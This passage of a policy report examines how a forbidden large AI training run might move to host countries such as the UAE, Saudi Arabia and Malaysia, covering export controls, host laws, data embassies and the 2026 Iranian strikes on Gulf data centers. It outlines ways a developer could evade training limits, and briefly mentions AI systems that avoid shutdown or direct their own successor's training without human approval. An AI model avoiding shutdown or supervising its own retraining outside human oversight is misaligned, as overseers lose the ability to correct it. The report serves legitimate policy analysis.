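
The new control would have to apply to all customers and to operators that train their own models, since G42 could break a training limit without renting its chips to anyone. Data centers in the United States would need a companion law, because an export rule does not apply there.

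The threshold would need to change as well. A limit on training counts total operations, which depend on both the number of chips and how long they run. Finishing 10²⁵ operations in ninety days takes about 59 million TPP, five times the current threshold, while finishing 10²⁴ takes 5.9 million TPP, half the threshold. Cloud operators that charge by the hour already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. From those records they could calculate the most computing a customer could have done and report anyone who came close to the limit.

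Many of the customers that operators reported would be doing inference, which would probably be legal. The hardest part of such a rule is distinguishing inference from training. A seller can check a company's owners in public registers and corporate filings, but an operator has to ask the customer what it is training, and the customer can lie. The operator could also look for signs of training, such as thousands of chips exchanging data continuously for weeks. A monitoring system like the one G42 is piloting might record more, if its customers and the host government accepted it.

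A developer could also split its work among several operators that don't know about each other. The November rule counts computing power by data center, so it would miss this unless the sites were linked. To enforce a ban on certain training, one body would have to collect the operators' reports and add them up by customer. The regulator would have to inspect the developer itself to enforce waiting periods like Amodei's.

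A BIS control on large training runs as an end use would probably be enough to stop new chip shipments, but there would still be legal doubts about applying it to chips already installed. The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would not fully remove those doubts, because it concerns access by foreign adversaries. To stop an American or Canadian company from training a forbidden model in Johor, Congress would have to pass a law covering remote access by anyone.

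## What the hosts' own laws allow and what their governments can see

American rules control who gets chips, but a host government could also make its own rules about training, or at least find out what its tenants are doing. As of early December 2026, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia do not seem to require anyone to give notice, submit a model for evaluation or get permission before a training run of any size. Their binding laws deal with personal data and the movement of chips. No public body in any of the three countries is known to be able to check what a large cluster is computing.

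A developer that trained a model in Johor and sold it in Europe would have to notify the European Commission under the AI Act, but would not have to tell the Malaysian government.

### The UAE's principles and free zones

The UAE has mostly issued nonbinding principles on AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025) describes a "soft law" approach across the Gulf. Its Emirati examples are AI ethics guidelines from December 2022 and a June 2024 charter of twelve principles for developing and using AI. Neither requires developers to do anything before training.

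The UAE's federal data protection law of 2021 is the binding law that comes closest to regulating AI training. Text collected from the web contains names and other personal details, so a developer may need a legal basis for using it. The law's duties depend on whose data the developer uses, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations on text without personal data would not raise an issue under it.

The UAE also has financial free zones with their own commercial law and regulators. The Dubai International Financial Centre added a rule on AI systems to its data protection regulations in 2023, which Crowell & Moring calls the first of its kind in the Middle East. An operator with offices in the zone and in the rest of Dubai must follow two sets of rules, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The Gulf Data Centre Opportunity and Legal Landscape in the GCC* (2026). A developer can therefore choose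 among data protection regimes within one country, but none of them appears to limit training.

The Emirati government can probably see more than its laws require, because it effectively controls G42. Officials could ask G42 about a tenant, or tell it to remove one, without passing a law. This helps only if the government wants to stop a restricted training run. EnterpriseAM reports that the United States also has an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against the smuggling of sensitive technology. The officer's job does not include checking what approved users train.

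### Saudi Arabia's guidelines and drafts

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law and has announced no formal process to pass one, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide from the international law firm CMS. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) is responsible for both promoting and regulating AI.

In July 2026 Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, launched a national framework for managing AI risks. It covers developers who design and train models, including large language models, but it is not binding. Mondaq's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework Means For Organisations* notes that it sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models.

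Saudi Arabia's draft Responsible AI Policy would require private companies that develop, operate or deploy AI there to register with SDAIA and renew every year, starting with large companies and high-risk sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) adds that some systems would need their own registration and that high-risk systems would face audits. SDAIA finished consulting on the draft in the first half of 2026 and does not seem to have issued a final version.

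SDAIA would learn from annual registration which companies develop AI, but not when one of them starts a large training run. It might learn more from the audits, depending on whether it classifies systems by intended use or by capabilities. If it goes by intended use, a model still in training might have no risk level.

Saudi Arabia's data protection law is already binding and allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), or twice that for repeat violations, according to The National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation would be about 0.01 percent of the value of the hypothetical $10 billion training run used earlier. Draft amendments would also require an impact assessment whenever a company processes personal data with "emerging technologies." The draft does not define that term, according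 to Gowling WLG's *Saudi Arabia's Proposed PDPL Implementing Regulation Amendments* (2026), so developers cannot yet tell whether it covers training a model. The assessment would concern privacy, so a developer could complete one and still train a dangerous model.

### What data embassies would mean for a haven

A *data embassy* is a data center in one country that operates under another country's law. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator proposed a Global AI Hub Law that would allow data embassies. CMS reported in 2026 that the kingdom had not enacted it, and the kingdom seems not to have done so since.

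Estonia and Luxembourg set the working precedent for data embassies with a 2017 agreement, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data center, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. Monaco has a similar arrangement with Luxembourg. These sites hold backups for small states, so they need little hardware, and Luxembourg knows roughly what they are for.

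The Saudi draft is much broader. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes three types of hub, each of which could occupy a whole data center or a marked-off part of one.

| Type of hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government's | Its own data and services |
| Extended | A foreign operator | The guest country's | The operator's data and services |
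| Virtual | A Saudi-incorporated provider that the kingdom has approved | That of the foreign state where the customers are based | The customers' data and services |

For a company trying to avoid strict rules at home, a hub could be worse than an ordinary Saudi data center. Suppose Congress banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations. An American company in an extended hub would operate under American law by agreement, so the ban might still apply there. In a virtual hub, American courts could issue binding orders about customers' data, which might include model weights, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. But a ban on training "in the United States" might not cover a hub on Saudi soil, even if American law applied there.

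A company from a country without limits on training would gain more, because it could keep its home rules even if Saudi Arabia later restricted training. A developer might also set up a subsidiary in a permissive country and rent from a virtual hub as a customer based there. The draft's final wording would have to specify whether the applicable law depends on the subsidiary's location or its parent's.

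Private hubs could also conflict with a treaty that requires inspections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would open every cluster larger than sixteen H100s to inspectors, but staff at private hubs would have immunities like those of diplomats. If Saudi Arabia joined the treaty after promising such immunity, it might need the guest country's consent before inspectors could enter.

Saudi Arabia's cabinet could end a hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the law's protections would then continue for 120 days so that tenants could move their data elsewhere. That is long enough to finish a ninety-day training run, but a tenant could not count on having the full 120 days because, according to CMS, Saudi authorities could intervene at any time against activity that threatened the national interest.

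None of this would change American chip controls. When the draft appeared, some analysts thought it would help the kingdom get restricted chips, Computer Weekly reported in May 2025. Washington has since approved chips for Humain without the law.

Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) says that G42 is promoting a similar idea, in which governments would store data in its centers as protection against disasters and cyberattacks. Jesse Marks of the consulting firm Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM that accepting sensitive work it cannot see is a "big ask" for a host, and that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. If he is right, a data embassy could give a tenant legal protection against its host but not secrecy.

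### What Malaysia knows about its data centers

Malaysia's existing rules concern chips that leave the country. On July 14, 2025, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or to move them through Malaysia. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases the permit on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers items that are not on Malaysia's control list and requires at least 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or has good reason to suspect that an item will be misused. According to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*, the ministry meant the permit to fill a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

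A company that imports chips and keeps them in Johor does not need this permit, even if it rents them to a foreign developer.

In November 2026, after the Megaspeed scandal, statements by Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, showed the limits of the government's knowledge. On November 12 he said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then re-exported them. Six days later he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants breaking American rules in this way. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Both statements could be true if the first was based on suspicion or referred to re-exports that were legal at the time.

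On November 24 Johari said that the ministry also had no details yet from operators about their customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies that rent out only the building and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

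On December 1, Johari told Parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips and that he had asked Washington for a list of buyers. He said the government and customs needed the list to build a register and check whether anyone later shipped the equipment elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

The US government may not have a full list either, since most shipments to Malaysia needed no American license before November 19. Nvidia and the server makers probably have the best records of earlier sales. BIS will learn more about new chips under the November rule, but the chips most useful for a forbidden training run in the next few months are already installed. A list of buyers would also leave out anyone who rents the chips.

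### Malaysia's planned laws

Malaysia is working on two laws. One is a data center bill, which the government expects to present to Parliament in 2027. It would support a new duty to declare chips, under which operators would have to report their electricity use, locations and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells) they import. On November 24 Johari limited the duty to GPUs under American export controls. That covers the Nvidia chips a developer would want, but a cluster of Huawei chips might go undeclared.

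The usefulness of the declarations will depend on details the government has not settled. The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that Johari did not specify whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. The chip model matters because, for the same rated power, B200s do about 60 percent more computation at 16-bit precision than H100s. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts.

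Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in November that no rule requires a data center to tell the authorities if a flood damages it, according to Malaysiakini. He wants the law to require it.

The other law, the AI Governance Bill, could matter more for training. Malaysia's 2024 AI guidelines created no specific legal duties, and the government wants to replace them with a general law in early 2027. The bill would cover both developers and deployers, and the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). Gobind has said it should address systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, which is close to the worry behind the proposed American limits.

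His other remarks suggest that the main controls would apply after training. In Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026), he says that highly capable or autonomous systems need safety controls, testing and human oversight before wider use. A developer that trained a model in Johor and deployed it only abroad might never reach that stage in Malaysia. But the government has not presented the bill, and a law that covers the whole life cycle could require developers to report large training runs.

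Malaysia has also created an AI safety institute, whose tasks include safety benchmarks, risk assessments and incident reporting. Of all the bodies in the three main host countries, it comes closest to being able to evaluate a model, but it is new and nothing suggests that it can inspect a training cluster. Gobind said in September that the current priority was to build competent oversight bodies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia plans to tighten regulation of AI tech*.

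### Singapore and Brazil

Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. It set up an AI safety institute in 2024, which gives it more technical expertise than most hosts, but the institute does not license training runs.

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority took the rare step of stopping some AI training, ordering Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. The order covered Brazilians' data wherever Meta trained on it, so it would have applied to servers in Texas, but it would not have stopped a foreign company from training on other people's data in the Brazilian state of Ceará. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the bill also needed the lower house's approval.

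### What the hosts have said about limits on advanced AI

The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, but Malaysia did not. The declaration recognizes that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, so no host opposed it. Neither the declaration nor the resolution limits AI training.

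The strongest promise came from two Emirati organizations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which joined Western and Asian developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The commitments are voluntary, and each signatory sets its own thresholds. They could discourage G42 from training a dangerous model, but they do not clearly require it to refuse a tenant that wants to train one.

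Saudi Arabia has put more effort into AI ethics than into limits on AI. It hosts a research center on AI ethics under UNESCO's auspices and hosted a UNESCO forum on the subject in September 2026. Middle East AI News' *Saudi designates 2026 as Year of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that it joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group that works with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to InDiplomacy, SDAIA says it ranks third worldwide in contributions to the OECD's AI policy database, with more than 60 policies. This work makes it harder to portray the kingdom as lawless, but most of the policies described here are voluntary or still drafts.

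Malaysia has come closest to answering the question directly. In October 2026 Gobind was asked in Parliament about global calls to slow AI development until governments had rules, ethical standards and plans to protect workers. He did not endorse a slowdown, and replied that AI should develop together with the ability to control its risks, according to the state news agency Bernama.

The hosts' public agreements with Washington cover chips, customers and investment. None of the five governments seems to have publicly supported or rejected an international cap on training.

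### Trusted suppliers or sellers of light rules

The hosts have good reasons to want a reputation for reliability. The UAE's better access to chips rests partly on its export enforcement. The day before the November rule took effect, Malaysia's minister told data centers to comply with it. Gobind told The Star that a trusted destination for AI investment needs strong regulation and effective enforcement. When Saudi Arabia's communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, visited Silicon Valley in September, he offered foreign AI companies computing capacity, capital and customers. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) does not describe him advertising light regulation.

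However, competition for investment may weaken oversight. Digital Watch's *Rapid AI growth tests regulation in the Gulf* argues that the race for foreign capital makes it harder for Gulf regulators to impose strict rules. The Saudi regulator's announcement in Riyadh Daily, *CST Publishes a Public Consultation for the Global AI Hub Law* (2025), promoted the law by offering large AI and cloud companies "levels of sovereignty and privileges suitable for their customers." Malaysia approved 117 data centers without requiring operators to identify their customers, and the lack of this requirement may have attracted some of them.

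The two cases are compatible, because a host can be strict about Washington's concerns and relaxed about everything else. So far Washington's concern has been China. Malaysia introduced its export permit after American pressure and made it effective the day it was announced, but it has been much slower to write rules that no foreign government demanded. If Washington made chip supplies depend on a training limit, Malaysia could probably adopt the limit within weeks. Enforcing it would take longer, because officials would first have to find out who was using the machines.

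## What the 2026 war with Iran showed about Gulf data centers

The physical risk to Gulf data centers was hypothetical until 2026. In late February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. Some of these weapons hit data centers. A host country can offer developers light rules, but it can't guarantee them three months without an attack in which to finish a training run.

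### What Iran hit

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides each of its regions into at least three *availability zones*, groups of data centers separated so that a fire or power failure in one should not stop the others. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

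On the afternoon of March 1, objects struck a data center in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and its generators while it fought the blaze. AWS's main storage service kept working because AWS designed it to survive the loss of one zone. About 17 hours later, a second zone lost power. Storage requests began to fail, and customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region.

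AWS logged the first problems in Bahrain within minutes of the second UAE failure. It later confirmed that drones had hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that another had damaged a building in Bahrain by landing nearby. A developer who kept a backup cluster in a neighboring Gulf state could therefore lose both clusters on the same morning.

EnterpriseAM reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps justified its attack in Bahrain by claiming that Amazon's data center there had helped supply American forces with intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* describes a later cruise missile attack on the site, after which Iranian state media claimed the site had been "destroyed." AWS's public log does not describe that attack.

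Google, Microsoft and Oracle also run data centers in the region, but only Amazon had reported damage when TechTarget published *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, soon after the first strikes.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been targeted by Iran during the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

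On October 10 the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked the main airport in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia's capital, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 300. The organizers of the Future Investment Initiative, the kingdom's main investment conference, then postponed it from late October to 2027, The National reports. The attack didn't damage any known data center, but it showed that Riyadh, where Humain plans one of its first sites, is within the Houthis' range.

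### How long the outages lasted

AWS's outlook for recovery steadily worsened. On March 1 it expected to restore power in the UAE within hours, and on March 2 it expected repairs to take at least a day. On April 30 it said that restoring normal operations in both countries would take several months. On September 15 it announced that it could not recover resources and data held only in the UAE zone where the fire had started.

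Markovic (2026) points out in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that the loss in Bahrain was greater. A second Bahraini zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline, and AWS can't recover data that customers kept only there. In mid-November its status page still listed both outages as unresolved. AWS has promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

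Most customers had moved by then. The database company MongoDB, which runs its service partly on AWS, kept its own record in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On March 2 it said customers with copies in other regions might notice little or no disruption. From March 26 it could no longer modify databases in Bahrain, and by April 1 it could not move or restore them either. Customers there had about three and a half weeks after the first strike to get their data out.

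AP called the wider disruption localized and limited, but EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* says the strikes took down banking, transport and food delivery apps, including some outside the region. AWS suspended billing in both regions and reportedly gave customers $150 million in credits, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026).

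### What a strike would cost a training run

A bank that loses its servers in Dubai can send its customers to servers in Frankfurt if it keeps a current copy of its data there. A training run happens on one cluster, so if a strike disables that cluster, the developer needs a checkpoint stored somewhere else and enough similar chips to continue.

Storing the checkpoint elsewhere is fairly easy. Developers typically save each weight along with two running averages that the training method uses, which takes about 12 bytes per weight. K2-Horizon's flagship has 375 billion weights, so its checkpoint would take up 4.5 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second line would carry it abroad in six minutes. The 21.6 terabytes of training data that the institute published would take about half an hour. A developer who sent a checkpoint abroad every day would lose about a day of work in a strike, or roughly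 1 percent of a ninety-day run.

Finding the chips is much harder. A formula for the day on which an interrupted run finishes is

finish day = t + g + (T − t + s) ÷ r,

where T is the planned length of the run in days, t is the day of the strike, and g is the number of days before a replacement cluster starts work. The number of days of training lost since the last surviving checkpoint is s, and r is the replacement cluster's speed compared with the original. The table uses invented figures for a ninety-day run that a strike stops on day 45.

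| Situation | Lost work (s) | Gap (g) | Relative speed (r) | Finish day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cluster in reserve, daily checkpoints abroad | 1 | 3 | 1 | 94 |
| Equal cluster found after two months | 1 | 60 | 1 | 151 |
| Cluster a third as fast in reserve | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 186 |
| Checkpoints only at the struck site, equal cluster found after two months | 45 | 60 | 1 | 195 |

A developer with a reserve cluster loses a few days, but without one the run can easily take twice as long, and the model may be out of date by the time it is finished. The third row is realistic for the hosts in this report because Oracle's site on Batam, in Indonesia, has about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI expects in the first phase of Stargate UAE. The last row resembles what happened to AWS customers who kept everything in one place.

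Keeping an equal cluster in reserve would nearly double the hardware bill, although the developer could use it for inference in the meantime. A company training lawfully in Abu Dhabi could also rent chips in Texas after a strike, but a company avoiding an American ban would have to find a second permissive host with thousands of available chips, preferably outside the Gulf. Copying the checkpoint abroad would also give another government a chance to find it.

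An attack can stop a training run even if the chips survive. Much of the disruption at Amazon's data centers came from lost power and the water firefighters used, and AWS also had to repair cooling systems. A training cluster needs nearly all its chips working together, so a hit on a substation or a row of chillers could halt it. Flight closures might also delay spare parts. Much of the region's airspace closed when the war began, and Dubai's airport shut for three days.

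By itself, though, the risk of a strike should deter a company less than an equal risk of being cut off by a government, because a strike does not bring fines or lose the company its home market. In the earlier example, a run was worth $10 billion and being caught cost another $30 billion, so each percentage point of risk that a government would stop the run cost the company $400 million on average. A percentage point of strike risk would cost at most $100 million, and less if the run could resume. If a developer were hiding a forbidden run, a strike could also expose it to repair crews, insurers or the press.

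The probability of a strike is hard to estimate. At least four of Amazon's six Gulf zones had failed by the end of April, while its competitors had reported no damage as of shortly after the first strikes. The risk of a strike also changes over time, unlike the constant monthly risk of a cutoff assumed in the earlier calculation. It was very low until late February and then rose within days. A ninety-day run that started on January 1 would have been two-thirds finished when drones hit the first AWS building.

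### What investors and builders did

Investment in Gulf data centers continued. In May, EnterpriseAM described investors as "recalibrating, not retreating," with planned projects worth $46.1 billion in the UAE and $35.3 billion in Saudi Arabia still going ahead. An energy analyst told the publication that the war had made electricity cheaper inside the Gulf because producers could not export their fuel. EnterpriseAM also warned that large cloud companies would start looking elsewhere if the war dragged on.

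A wartime disruption at Saudi Arabia's Jubail petrochemical complex reduced the supply of a resin used in circuit boards, and some board makers' material costs rose by as much as 40 percent. That makes servers more expensive everywhere, so it gives developers no particular reason to avoid the Gulf.

The biggest change is that the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus will probably be split into smaller sites. Two of Reuters' sources say officials are considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The new design would include electronic jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the cost or the timetable. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

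The sources expect the first phase of construction, which includes the 200 megawatts due in December, to continue with some added protection. The delay from the third quarter to the fourth is small and may be unrelated to the war.

OpenAI's commitment is less certain. It was supposed to take a fifth of the campus's capacity, but in September Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had not signed a lease. OpenAI told Reuters the same month that it was making "good progress" with the UAE. The war may explain the delay, but OpenAI's American projects had also run into trouble. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* describes arguments with Oracle and SoftBank over responsibilities, and lenders who refused to finance OpenAI's own data centers.

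Humain's schedule does not seem to have changed. It announced its 84-megawatt Nvidia order days after the organizers postponed the investment conference. The American customer's share is due to start arriving in June 2027, though the customer could still withdraw because the agreements are not final.

Ordinary protection is cheap compared with the chips. Security consultants told Forbes, according to EnterpriseAM, that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, and that advanced security can add up to 5 percent to construction costs. But fences don't stop drones. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so an owner would need separate cover, which probably costs more now that insurers have seen data centers burn.

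### Reliance on American air defense

A data center company can reinforce its buildings, but it depends on a government to shoot down missiles, and the Gulf governments rely heavily on the United States for that. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status it shares only with India, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Major Non-NATO Allies. Their reliance on US defense gives Washington leverage over Gulf hosts in addition to chips. If the United States banned large training runs, an Emirati government that allowed one would be defying the country that helps defend its airports and oil terminals.

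The war has probably strengthened this tie. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long marketed themselves as safe. Governments trying to win back investors have less room to quarrel with the United States, their main protector. The UAE has also seen that siding with Washington brings benefits, since BIS cited the country's role in the war when it eased the chip rules in July.

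Still, withdrawing air defense would be a clumsy way to enforce a limit on AI. It would endanger American troops at Al Dhafra and the American companies' machines nearby, and it would punish a whole country for one training run. So far Washington has used access to chips to influence Gulf AI policy, and chips are much easier to withhold in small amounts. The United States also wants to keep its Gulf bases, so an Emirati government could reasonably bet that Washington would not abandon it over a data center.

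Iran fired at Gulf states because they host American forces, so the alliance that helps defend Stargate UAE also makes it a target. A country without American bases would be safer from Iran but might find it harder to get chips.

The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that it is now "a valid point of argument and debate" among cloud companies whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to chips. If BIS made this exposure a factor in chip access, a Gulf host might have to show that it could defend a data center before it could get the chips for it.

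### The case that regions build successfully under fire

Soliman sees no reason for the war to stop the Gulf's plans. He told EnterpriseAM that the region is "not the first" to build computing infrastructure under fire, and that Ukraine has done it "brilliantly" under constant Russian threat.

The comparison with Ukraine is fair for cloud services and construction, since most of Amazon's customers kept operating and Gulf projects have mostly continued. But Ukraine protected much of its government data by copying it to foreign clouds early in the invasion, and it is not known to have hosted a training run on tens of thousands of chips. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a single large cluster could run undisturbed for three months.

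It may be more relevant to a developer backed by a government. A private company that lost a cluster might give up on the model, while a state could accept the loss as part of the war and rebuild, as Ukraine does with its power stations. But a Gulf state would need new chips, almost certainly American ones.

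## Four cases of moving a forbidden training run to a host country

Suppose that in 2027 the United States forbids fully automated successor runs, in which an AI system designs, starts and supervises the training of its own replacement and no person approves the main decisions. A few allies pass the same law, but China and the host countries do not. Such a run could still move to a host country in four ways. An American company could use its own cluster in the UAE. G42 or Humain could use chips they already have. A host could buy Chinese chips. Or a developer could shrink the work until it fits on a few hundred chips.

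The table sets each option against the six things a haven needs.

| Requirement | American developer in the UAE | G42 or Humain | Chinese chips | A few hundred chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | License-free for eight companies | Numbers delivered undisclosed | Scarce outside China | Easy to rent |
| Power | 200 MW due in December 2026 | About 100 MW for each 2025 approval | More electricity for the same work | Under 1 MW |
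| Staff | The developer's own | Few with frontier experience | Must learn Huawei's software | A small team |
| Money | Private investors | State funds | State funds | About $2 million for 90 days |
| Permissive government | UAE must agree or look away | The same state backs the company | Host must risk American anger | None need notice |
| Safety from being cut off | Weak, because American law can reach the company | Better, because installed chips keep running | Depends on Beijing and Huawei | Good, because the work is hard to find |

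A ban on automated training runs would be hard to police anywhere, because it concerns who makes the decisions. An automated run draws the same electricity and sends the same traffic between chips as one that people supervise. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the developer's records or an employee willing to talk.

### An American developer uses its own cluster in the UAE

OpenAI is the clearest example because it is the main customer of Stargate UAE, although nothing suggests that it plans a forbidden run. To move one there, it would need consent from its board, from G42, which owns the site, and in practice from the Emirati government. It would not need approval from BIS, because eight American companies, including OpenAI, can already bring chips into the UAE without a license. Anthropic is not one of the eight, so it would have to apply for a license or rent machines from a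 company that is.

If OpenAI got every chip in the first 200 megawatts, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two weeks, and a frontier run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ would take about eleven months. Adding more capacity would be slow. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took around 22 months before the war, slightly less than in the United States. It also estimates that, with a six-month wartime delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing hardware, and war insurance, a UAE data center would earn less than an American one. A developer that started building only after a ban would probably wait about two years for its first chips.

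Whether the ban covered the company's training abroad would depend on how Congress worded it. American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. If the law forbade "training" without mentioning foreign sites, OpenAI would have a serious argument that it could train in Abu Dhabi.

Congress could remove the argument by explicitly applying the restriction to American companies and citizens wherever they work. Section 744.6 of the export regulations already does something similar. According to the July rule in the Federal Register, it restricts what Americans may do to support certain foreign missile projects, as well as what they may ship. BIS probably could not extend that section to AI training without new legislation, because the 2018 Act limits its power over people's activities to purposes such as weapons and foreign military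 intelligence.

A training run's location can also be unclear. Engineers in California could start and watch the run, and the AI system directing it could be on servers in Texas, while only the training took place in Abu Dhabi. Even a ban limited to American soil might cover that arrangement. To avoid that risk, the company would have to send both its staff and its best existing model to the UAE.

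Sending the model carries a different risk, theft of its weights. Since the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, no American license requirement specifically covers exporting a model's weights, so the move could be legal. But Just Security argues that the July rule left the US government with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which makes weights harder to protect. Chavez reports that Microsoft considered a "vault within a vault" for its Emirati site, with separate physical and digital barriers around the chips and weights. A developer rushing to avoid a ban would have less time to build such protections.

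Officials might need months to learn that the run existed, but stopping it would then be quick. The company's engineers could halt the job within minutes, and a court order or threat of prosecution would probably persuade the company to do so within days. If it refused, BIS could cut off its chip supply, and G42 could switch off the electricity.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI has signed a lease at Stargate UAE, or how the UAE would respond if the US government ordered an American tenant to stop work that Emirati law allowed. The UAE could refuse to enforce an American court order, but it would have trouble getting American engineers to disobey the order.

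### G42 or Humain uses chips it already has

If G42 or Humain did the run itself, consent would take only one decision, because the state effectively controls each company. A smaller shareholder such as Microsoft or Aramco could object but probably could not prevent the run.

Nobody outside G42, Humain and their suppliers seems to know how many chips the two companies have. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before July 2026, and Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. If either company had 35,000 GB300s in one cluster, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 38 days. A frontier run on the same cluster would take more than two and a half years.

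Staffing would be a problem for an ordinary frontier run. Just Security cites a workforce report's estimate that only around 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. Those educated abroad could leave, and many could face prosecution at home if their own governments joined the ban.

An automated run needs fewer people, but it needs a model that can do their work. K2-Horizon's flagship, the best model from an Emirati institute, found fewer than half as many errors in mathematics papers as GPT-6 Astra did. If only the leading American models could manage a run, G42 would need one of them. It could pay for access over a network, which the American provider could cut off in minutes, or it could get the weights from a willing developer or by theft. So for this type of ban, the main obstacle could be getting the model rather than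 the chips.

The Emirati state could also try to take over machines that belong to American companies. Chavez describes a preliminary 2025 agreement to send the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about 400,000 for American companies and 100,000 for G42. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, recognize that a state might pool its chips to build one huge model, but they think that nationalizing data centers and combining them would not be straightforward, and that spreading chips among several companies reduces the risk. The machines would be at different sites on different networks, and the American operators could lock accounts and erase software before handing anything over.

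Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also give rough quantities for judging a deal. They consider tens of thousands of chips over two or three years manageable. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put a Gulf company on track for frontier-scale data centers, and more than a million by 2027 could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world. If G42's 100,000 chips a year were GB300s, they would pass 400,000 H100-equivalents in about 19 months. The thresholds are from May 2025, when the largest data center had around 200,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has more than seven times that computing power, so 400,000 H100-equivalents would no longer put a company at the frontier, but they would still be enough for training runs far above most proposed limits.

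### How long a cluster keeps working without American support

If BIS revoked Humain's licenses or let G42's approval lapse in April 2027, new chips would stop arriving. Repairs, spare parts and software updates might stop too, but the installed machines would keep running. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

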